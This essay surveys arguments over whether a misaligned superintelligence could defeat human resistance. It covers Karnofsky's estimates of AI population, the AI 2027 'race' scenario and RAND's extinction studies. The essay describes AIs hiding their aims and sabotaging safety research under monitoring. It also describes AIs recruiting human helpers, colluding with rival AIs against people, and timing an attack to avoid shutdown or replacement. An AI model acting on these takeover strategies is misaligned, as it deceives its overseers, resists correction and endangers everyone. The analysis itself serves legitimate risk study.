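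Kulveit and colleagues think that people who own AIs could still lose power, because AIs may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise them. They also cite England's landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost much of its influence to entrepreneurs. The critics' argument is convincing as long as the owners' AIs do what the owners want. If those AIs were superintelligent and had goals of their own, the owners would eventually be as powerless as everybody else.

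Most people would have no more power under a small group of human rulers than under AIs, and they might be treated more harshly. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, while developers reward AIs for being kind and helpful. It concedes that, as AIs become superhuman, training might increasingly reward them for tricking people into overrating their work. The kindness of present models is also weaker evidence of how an AI would treat people if it had already taken power against their will.

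Another criticism, made by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that stories of gradual decline leave out conflict. In these stories, each change reinforces the next, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening and organise against it, and that even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheavals large enough to change its course. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, but they expect strikes, votes and protests to lose force as institutions need people less, so late opposition would have little power.

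Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a comfortable life without power may not last. People would hold an ever smaller share of the world's wealth and would have to compete with AIs for land, energy and raw materials that the AIs could use more productively. Food and housing could become unaffordable even while the economy boomed by every usual measure, and firms might stop maintaining supply chains that only people needed. They think this could plausibly end in human extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, estimates a 50% chance of extinction through pollution, exhausted resources or war after a gradual handover.

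For people to live comfortably without being in charge, there therefore seems to have to be at least one powerful agent that wants them to live and is secure enough to act on that wish. A single superintelligence that cared even slightly about people could meet both conditions. In a market of competing AIs, one that set aside land and energy for people might lose business to another that didn't.

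## The view that human resistance would fail

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to defeat human resistance because it would think better than people do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that even AIs no smarter than people could win, because there could be so many of them.

### A better player

Most people who played chess against Magnus Carlsen, for years the world's strongest player, could be sure of losing without knowing how, because they would have to be as good as he is to predict each of his moves. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, uses this example to explain why someone can expect a superintelligence to win without being able to describe its plan. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. If this is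 right, people gain little by thinking of a defence against every attack they can imagine, because the AI could choose an attack they can't imagine.

Chess ratings show how completely skill can decide a game. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect an average score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

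Skill matters this much only where there are good moves left to find. A careful child can draw every game of noughts and crosses against any opponent, however intelligent, because the game is small enough to learn completely. AISafety.info agrees, but says the real world easily leaves enough room for such moves. How much room physics and the limits of computation leave is disputed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology and making money. It would not need all six at the start, since an AI that could improve its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the rest.

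The comparison with chess leaves out differences in resources and information. Both players start with the same pieces, and Carlsen would probably lose to a decent club player if he started without his queen and rooks. A new superintelligence would be at a greater disadvantage, because it would have no army, land or factories, and its opponents would own the computers it ran on. Chess players also see the whole board, whereas an AI would have to guess what officials had noticed, which weapons were secret and how crowds would react. Better reasoning helps with such guesses but can't replace missing facts. However, people would be missing facts too, possibly more important ones, since they might not know that a conflict had begun.

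AISafety.info also compares people with chimpanzees, which fits the unequal start a little better. Humans are physically weaker, but they would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if there were as many chimpanzees as people. But they would do so with weapons and organisations that took many thousands of years to develop, and a few unarmed people surrounded by hostile chimpanzees would be in serious trouble. The more intelligent side seems to win reliably once it has had time to produce tools. An AI that thinks much faster than people would need less time, but it would still need some, and people might use that time to stop it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle three questions, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

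### A larger population

Karnofsky asks whether AIs with roughly human abilities in research and planning could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if they worked together to overthrow humanity. He assumes that each AI can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer, and he sets aside the question of why AIs would attack.

His estimate of their number relies on the fact that training an AI takes vastly more computing power than running it. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with the human brain to forecast when AI would transform the world. He assumed that around 2036 a developer would spend 10³⁰ FLOP on training a human-level AI, and that each copy would then need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computing power used in training could therefore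 run the AI for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Spread over a single year, this is 300 million copies. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. The copies would also work day and night. Someone with a full-time job works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the copies could do the work of about 1.3 billion people.

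Karnofsky regards this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could also find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. One reader objected that the developer might have spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had succeeded.

As of 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing, was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Karnofsky's method, that much computing power would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. But the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around 2030, well before 2036.

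Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run an AI still looks reasonable. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token (a word or part of a word). GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that would take a person an hour. To work at a human pace, it would need between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and Karnofsky's figure is towards the top of that range.

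More importantly, there is now far more hardware for running AIs than one training run would use. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI alone could run about 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once on hardware built with the memory chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million on the best models. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion with cheaper models. So a population close to the one that Karnofsky imagined for 2036 could exist before 2030, although delays in building data centres could hold it back. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*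 (Emberson). If it kept growing that fast after 2027, agents on the best models would outnumber people of working age within about three to four years.

The agents in these counts may not be equivalent to Karnofsky's human-level workers. When Epoch AI estimated the number of OpenAI's digital workers in 2025, it counted only work on tasks that AIs could already do. There were many other human tasks that AIs could not do with any amount of computing power. The first AIs to match top experts might also need to think at great length about each problem, in which case the same hardware would run far fewer of them. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress if they could not divide up their work and recombine the results.

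The AIs' numbers also matter only if they are on the same side. Many people expect powerful AIs held by different companies and governments to keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this would not protect people if the AIs preferred to cooperate against them. A reader doubted that they would, since even a small difference in goals might ruin cooperation between two very determined AIs. Karnofsky conceded that there was no clear answer, but he thought AIs built by very similar methods could well have more in common with each other than with humans. If a superintelligence consisted of many copies of one model, they would cooperate more easily than rival AIs.

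Keeping the number of AIs small might not remove the danger. Karnofsky uses Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world with plenty of computers and few AIs. A single AI that escaped into such a world could rent hardware, run copies of itself, and use their earnings to rent more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that five of the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But little of the rest is idle, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that competition for computing power will raise the price of the best models. An escaped AI would have to outbid paying customers or steal from them, and either might attract attention.

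### From hiding to open conflict

Accounts of an AI takeover differ in detail but mostly follow the same order. The AI hides its aims, acquires money and human helpers, gains control of physical infrastructure, and acts openly only when it is likely to win. In Bostrom's account, too, the AI prepares covertly before doing anything people could recognise as an attack.

At first the AI has good reason to work well and avoid trouble. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable, and an AI that caused trouble would interrupt this. He compares the AIs to a population that is ready for revolution but avoids isolated attacks on the government until it has a real chance of success. A few AIs might still misbehave and get caught, but he did not expect that to make the whole world stop using AI. So far he has been right, since people kept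 using AI after OpenAI caught its agents breaking into other companies' systems in 2026.

An AI could do harm without a body, contrary to what many people think, because a great deal of power in the modern world passes through computers and people will do physical work for an employer they have never met. AISafety.info gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions anonymously and could have done so without being human. Karnofsky asks how worried people would be about a vast population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks AIs could win human allies by paying, deceiving or threatening people, or by sincerely promising to treat them better after the takeover.

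Relying on human helpers would be risky, though. Suppose that an AI has a hundred helpers who know its plan, and that each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The AI could reduce this risk by telling its helpers very little. Someone who leases out a warehouse doesn't need to know what it is for, and may not know that the tenant is an AI. But the larger the project became, the more the AI would have to explain.

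To survive open conflict, the AIs would need a place to keep their computers and make their machines, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". It might officially belong to a human ally, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise. Or it might be inside an AI company, where the AIs would pretend to work on the company's projects while using its servers for their own. From there they could earn money, buy property, develop weapons and build robots.

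Karnofsky accepts that if everyone could see that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas with most of the servers and drastically reduce the AIs' numbers. He therefore expects the AIs to wait. By the time they acted, they might have many sites, some secret, and enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries. Armies might also depend on AI for communications, planning and drones, in which case a general who suspected the AI would have to fight either without it or with equipment it might control.

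This reply is strong if armed forces have already handed much of their work to AI. A force that had kept separate communications and weapons that people could operate by hand would be much harder to disable. So the AI's advantage in the final stage depends largely on what people let it run in the earlier stages.

### Nothing to rally against

People might not unite against an AI takeover even if they saw the danger. A reader suggested to Karnofsky that they would, because a civil war divides people with competing interests, whereas almost everybody would lose from a takeover. The reader did not think this objection was strong, however, because humanity has a mixed record of uniting to solve global problems. How people respond to warnings depends partly on the evidence, but if an AI concealed what it was doing, even people who would readily fight would have difficulty resisting.

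To resist together, people need to believe that there is an enemy and expect others to believe it too. A country that shuts down its AIs on a suspicion gives up the income and medical research they provide and may fall behind its rivals. If no one can prove that the AI has done anything wrong, those who want to fight it have to ask everyone to make a large sacrifice because of what it might do later.

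The AI's good behaviour is poor evidence that it is safe, because a patient misaligned AI would behave in the same way. Suppose that people initially give a 20% chance that an AI is misaligned, and that they think a misaligned AI would have a 50% chance of giving itself away within a year. If a year passes without incident, they should lower their estimate to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

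But if a misaligned superintelligence would never give itself away, they have learned nothing from the year, and their estimate should stay at 20%. People who underestimate how well it can hide will therefore trust it more each year for no good reason, and those who keep warning about it will seem to have been wrong.

Perfect concealment would be hard, especially for the AIs that come before a superintelligence. The agents at OpenAI tried to hide what they had done and failed. However, an AI may not need to hide everything. If the evidence has an innocent explanation and acting on it requires a large sacrifice, doubt may be enough to stop people.

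### The race ending of AI 2027

The best-known attempt to describe a takeover from beginning to end is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. They compare predicting a superintelligence's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They still chose one path, because working out a concrete story forced them to think about each step. The scenario has two endings, and everyone dies in the one called "race".

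By September 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each a better AI researcher than any human and about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 is misaligned. It wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it has almost no concern for people. An older AI that monitors Agent-4 finds that it does better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been putting some of its ability into sabotaging the work. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. An employee leaks the findings, causing a public outcry. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

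Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 becomes an adviser to senior officials, who find it better than any human employee. It considers a coup at the end of 2027 but decides against it, since people could probably still shut it down. In 2028 it persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both governments set up special economic zones, where human workers build robot factories on the AIs' instructions. By the end of the year these zones are making a million robots a month.

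The two AIs have meanwhile secretly agreed to support each other against humans. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. It serves the two AIs, though people believe it will serve America and China. Most people live in luxury on a basic income, and their trust grows each week that nothing bad happens. In 2030 the robot economy needs the land that people occupy. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the rest.

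The story would end the same way without several of its most dramatic elements. The biological weapons are not decisive, because by 2029 everyone already knows that the AIs could overpower humanity. Superhuman persuasion is not decisive either, since Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. The dates matter even less, because a delay of a year or two would not change the story's logic. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) later put the figure at 70–90%.

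In the scenario's other ending, which branches off at the same vote, the committee chooses to slow down and humans remain in control. The race ending therefore shows how people might lose after seeing a warning and deciding it was too risky to act on, but it doesn't show that they would lose whatever they did.

Agent-4 must also build a more capable AI that shares its goals, a problem its makers failed to solve. If it could not, it would have as much reason as people do to fear its successor. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could, because it has hundreds of thousands of superhuman researchers and no need to explain the work honestly to anyone.

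People are also relying on the rivalry between the two AIs without knowing it. The Chinese AI is the only party that understands what Agent-5 is doing. If it had exposed Agent-5, perhaps in return for better treatment, people would have had evidence and a powerful ally. The secret agreement removes that chance. This is one of the more speculative steps, because each AI has to trust that the other won't gain more by betraying it.

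The robot economy affects the outcome as much as any other factor. Agent-5 avoids open conflict before the robot economy exists because it could lose. Afterwards it no longer needs human workers or permission. Investors pay for the factories and governments waive the rules that would have slowed them, so Agent-5 gains physical power without having to seize it.

If the AI had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of these four steps, given success at the earlier ones, its chance of succeeding at all four would be 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. Its overall chance could be much higher, because an AI that failed at one step might find another way to win. But the scenario can't show that another way exists. Anyone confident that one does is relying on the comparison with the grandmaster and assuming that the AI would survive its first mistake.

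## The view that human resistance could succeed

People who think resistance could work argue that a superintelligence would face obstacles that more intelligence doesn't remove. Humans are hard to wipe out, and much of the world is hard to predict. An AI that doubts it would win may also decide not to try, because it might not get a second chance if people caught it halfway through a takeover. Those who hold this view don't usually claim that humanity would be sure to win.

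### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

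Of the three threats they studied, Vermeer and his colleagues worried least about nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and Vermeer thinks some people would most likely survive even if every warhead exploded. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The RAND team worried more about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought an even deadlier pathogen was probably possible. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach each of them separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the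 team could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, challenged the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear what an AI would contribute.

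Vermeer concludes that human extinction would be immensely hard for an AI to cause, but that nobody can rule it out. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, win people's help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after its human maintainers were dead. Without all four, he thinks, the attempt would fail. He also warns that an attacker could combine several threats, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

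*Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, sets a similarly high bar but accepts that some possible catastrophes are currently too large for people to avoid or defend against.

How much protection people get from being scattered depends on whether the same thing can kill them all at once. Imagine a thousand isolated communities, each with only a 1% chance of living through a disaster. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

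1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

If the communities all live or die together, the chance is 1%. Distance and quarantine make their survival partly independent in a war or an epidemic, but they all share the same climate.

This weakens the report's claim that extinction is plausible only if someone intends it. The claim may well be true of the three threats RAND studied. But an AI that caused extinction through industrial expansion, which Greenblatt considers the most likely route, would not need to aim for extinction, and it would have no such aim to hide.

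### Survivors may still have lost

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of such dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might likewise need to kill only enough people to convince the rest that fighting was pointless.

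The comparison leaves out a lot. The Dutch army had already fought for four days and was losing, and most Dutch people could expect to survive an occupation. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have less reason to give up. On the other hand, the Netherlands regained its freedom because powerful allies elsewhere went on fighting for five years, and there would be no such allies after a worldwide takeover.

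An AI that ruled the world would also have time to destroy communities that survived at first. Suppose the thousand communities are now in hiding, and the AI has a 1% chance each year of finding and destroying any given one. Each community then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, chance of lasting a thousand years, and the chance that at least one of them lasts that long is about 4%. The Observatory points out that an AI that nobody could remove would have billions of years.

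One reader of the Observatory's reply defended RAND's choice of a narrow question. The reader added that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics had not named any that RAND missed. The Observatory answered that this matters less once an AI is in control, because it could then order some people to kill others, as governments have done in many genocides.

RAND's findings are therefore better evidence of what a defeat would look like than of how likely it is. If they are right, a takeover is less likely to begin with everyone's death and more likely to leave people alive under an AI's rule. Survival would count as successful resistance only if people could still regain control. Vermeer's last condition helps them do that, because an AI that still relied on human workers could not kill them all without destroying itself.

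### What no intelligence can do

Vermeer returned to the subject later in 2025 in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, written with Heitzenrater, a colleague at RAND. They reject the idea that a superintelligence would be all but omnipotent. They hypothesise that people could base their defences on limits that no intelligence can overcome, which come from physics, information theory and the difficulty of some computations. They don't expect perfect protection, and consider a defence good enough if it makes an attack so slow and expensive that people have time to notice and respond.

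The slowness of ordinary physical processes is a more practical obstacle to a superintelligence than the ultimate limits of physics. Concrete has to set, ships have to cross oceans, and an experiment on ageing in mice has to wait for the mice to age. For an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as people, a week's delay amounts to nineteen years of thinking. It could use that time to look for a quicker method, but it could not learn the result of an experiment nobody had run. The ultimate limits of physics are too remote to protect anyone. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a single watt could in principle power more than 10²⁰ erasures every second.

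Information theory sets a different kind of limit, because no amount of thought can extract a fact from evidence that doesn't contain it. If someone tosses a fair coin 128 times out of sight, even a superintelligence has only a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, of guessing the whole sequence. But it might instead persuade the person who tossed the coin to reveal the results. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, makes a similar point about the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency. The agency had many ways of getting around encryption, and most of them required no breakthrough in mathematics.

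Chaos limits foresight even when the evidence is excellent. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so that an initial error δ₀ becomes δ₀e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate of growth. If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches Δ, it stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ / δ₀).

Because the length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, better measurements extend it little. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days, and a million times more precisely by about twenty. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather, where atmospheric simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from reducing the initial error, δ₀, to zero.

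Chaos may also make human behaviour partly unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though it is unclear how far this is true of the whole brain. If chaos affects what people decide, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how someone would respond to its words, and precise, long-term manipulation would be harder.

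However, a system can be controllable without being predictable. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a palm will be leaning in a minute, but a person can keep it upright by correcting each small tilt. A reader made this objection in a discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, an essay about chaos. An AI in conversation could similarly watch how people reacted and adjust. It might not need to win over anyone in particular. If it approached a million people and 1% agreed to help, it would have ten thousand helpers.

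The AI would also leave 990,000 people who had refused and might report it. Unpredictability therefore protects people best when an AI needs secrecy or the cooperation of particular officials. Vermeer and Heitzenrater rely on this when they argue that persuasion is never assured and each attempt makes detection more likely.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a critique of their paper, considers this the paper's stronger part but is much more doubtful about the rest. Human attackers have already defeated many of the protections that the paper considers promising. People would need years to test and improve the others, and they might not have that long if AI improved rapidly. They would also have to protect food, water, power and weapons throughout the world, although many decision-makers don't yet believe there is a danger. Defences based on known science could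 also fail against an AI that discovered new science and built weapons from it, as physicists did with the atomic bomb.

These problems are most serious for anyone hoping to keep a superintelligence out for good. Vermeer and Heitzenrater mainly hope to slow it down and expose it, which requires less, though the delay would help only if people were ready to use it.

### Hard problems, and a limit that fell

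Some critics of AI risk argue that a superintelligence would face the same limits as people and get only slightly further, because some problems become far harder as they grow. Finding the best combination of n yes-or-no choices by trying them all means checking 2ⁿ combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Mathematicians still don't know whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, a question known as P versus NP, but most expect the answer to be no.

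*Complexity no Bar to AI* answers that results of this kind usually concern worst cases and exact solutions. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is famously hard, yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities and a route through 1.9 million that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, also notes that good tools now exist for many practical cases of such problems.

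An AI subject to the same limits could also beat people by being faster, using more computers or choosing an easier problem. Chess and Go are very hard in the mathematical sense, yet computers play both far better than any human. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the essay quotes, says robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people.

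This answer works less well when people can choose the problem. Designers of encryption look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, and an approximately correct key is usually useless. But nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and they could turn out to be easier than people believe.

In October 2026 AI refuted a well-known one. In a problem called 3-SAT, there is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, and each condition offers three ways of satisfying it. The task is to find out whether any set of answers satisfies the whole list. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that there is some constant c > 0 such that every method of solving 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn). OpenAI's AI found a method whose running time grows roughly as

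2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

Here O stands for a constant factor. Since √log n eventually outgrows log log n, the exponent falls below cn for any fixed c and large enough n, so the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof, Anthropic released its own refutation, and two researchers soon posted simpler versions. A month later, Cook (2026) described another simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

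The discovery has no direct practical use. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, log log n / √log n is about 0.97, so the formula gives almost no saving even before multiplying by the constant. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, while the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The method also brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, and P versus NP remained open in early December.

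Even so, the refutation is a reason for caution about limits supported mainly by people's failure to get past them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes from two years earlier on why people believed two similar conjectures. The main reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and found none, though the notes describe this as "not mathematical evidence". A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at finding such methods if they exist.

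AI has also confirmed a limit on what can be computed. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs in November of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. It implies that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a certain quantity, the permanent, for large grids of numbers, so even a superintelligence could not find one. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's hypothesis is therefore stronger where it relies on proved theorems and well-tested physics than where it relies on problems that people have merely failed to solve.

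### Whether intelligence brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the debate pays too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that people today differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. That power comes from knowledge and tools, and AI is another tool that can add to it.

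Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. Factories took about that long to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Companies also have reason to make sure an AI is reliable in minor tasks before they trust it with dangerous ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far exceed human ability in some of the skills a takeover would require. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

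The recent advances in mathematics are more consistent with this view than they might seem. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in a single night in October, though its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Mathematics is probably the field where progress depends least on anything besides intelligence, because there is nothing to build and no permission to get, and a computer can often check the result. An AI that wanted to reorganise a hospital or an army would depend on many people, however clever it was.

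But people may give an AI the power it lacks, as they do in *AI 2027* because each country fears falling behind the other. Such competition could shorten the timeline from decades to years. AIs may also act without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into other systems in 2026. Even if the prediction about persuasion is right, an AI could recruit people by paying them well, and they might reasonably think that helping it was in their interest.

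Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that a superintelligence exists, and they think loose talk about superintelligence has muddled the debate. In a November 2025 article written with Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues, they agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed systems that could do almost everything people can, but they still thought this unlikely. Their argument is therefore mainly a reason to expect that people will have time to prepare, and it is less reassuring about what would happen if a superintelligence arrived before they were ready.

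### An AI that is unsure of winning

People may be able to deter an AI that is stronger than they are, provided it doubts that an attack would succeed. As an illustration, say that an AI assigns a value of 100 to a successful takeover, 60 to carrying on peacefully, and 0 to a failed attempt that ends with people shutting it down. If its chance of success is p, an attack is worth 100p on average. The AI gains by attacking only if p is above 0.6, so at even odds it leaves people alone, although it would rather rule the world. More generally, let V be the value of victory, W the value of peace and F the value of failure. The AI attacks if

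p > (W − F) / (V − F).

Nuclear submarines deter attacks on the countries that own them for much the same reason. An enemy might destroy all of them in a first strike, but it can't be sure of doing so. People could lower an AI's estimate of p by hiding some of their defences from it, including any plans for an emergency shutdown. They could also raise the threshold by giving the AI more to lose.

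*Option control*, an essay on how to keep a superintelligence from taking over, describes a more ambitious aim than deterrence: leaving the AI with no option that has any real chance of leading to a takeover. The AI's motives would then no longer matter for preventing one. The essay notes that much of the discussion of AI alignment assumes this aim is unrealistic. The strongest version of that assumption is that only another superintelligence could stop a superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Deterrence doesn't require the chance of a successful takeover to be close to zero, so it could work even if this aim were out of reach.

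Deterrence requires that peace be worth something to the AI. Suppose that it wants as many galaxies as possible and that peace would leave it with a few data centres, worth 0.001 on the same scale. It would then attack if its chance of winning were above 1 in 100,000. People could make peace worth far more to it by promising it most of the universe, which they have no means of using yet. But the AI would have to believe that they would keep the promise and not retrain it or switch it off first. An AI with modest goals would be much easier to deter, because peace might already give it most of what it wanted.

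Deterrence also weakens as the AI's lead grows. In the original example, the threshold stays at 60%, while the AI's chance of success might rise from 30% this year to 70% next year and 95% the year after. The AI may also get better at judging its chances, for instance by reading officials' messages and rehearsing its plans in simulations. If Heninger and Johnson are right, it could never be certain how people would react. But an AI that is 95% sure of winning is still confident enough to attack when the threshold is 60%.

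An AI with p = 0.7 might still hold back because it expected better odds later. If it waits a year for p to reach 0.95, and there is a 10% chance that people discover its aims in the meantime and shut it down, then waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.95 × 100 ≈ 86,

compared with 70 for attacking at once. If the chance of discovery is 40%, waiting is worth only 57, and the AI does better to attack now. Close supervision could therefore provoke an attack that would otherwise have come later. The same is true of a company's plans to replace one model with the next, since an AI that is about to lose its position has little to gain from peace. An early attack could be terrible, but people would have a better chance of defeating it, and afterwards they would know what they were dealing with.

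Weaker sides have sometimes won by making victory take more lives and money than the stronger side would accept. The United States left Vietnam and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan despite having much stronger armies than their opponents. Both could withdraw, and both needed soldiers willing to keep fighting. A superintelligence that relied on the Earth's factories would have nowhere to withdraw to, and one with a robot army would not need the support of conscripts or voters. It would still have to protect its power stations and chip factories from people who knew how they worked.

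In *AI 2027*, doubts about winning deter the AI Agent-5 from attempting a coup for more than two years. People use that time to build the robot economy that removes those doubts. They would have been harder to defeat if the AI had still needed human workers to keep its computers running.

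## How long a superintelligence would need people

If everybody died tomorrow, the world's AIs would stop running soon afterwards, because people operate the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips. The research group AI Impacts writes that for an AI in that position, "Murdering all humans is suicide". Few people dispute this about the AIs of 2026, but opinions differ on how long it will stay true.

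Much of the disagreement about what a superintelligence would do depends on how long it would need people. While it needs them, it has a reason to keep them alive even if it is indifferent to them, and workers who refuse to serve it can do it real damage. Thompson's argument for trade also holds only while that need lasts. An AI could take the routes to extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares describe only once machines can do the work that keeps it running.

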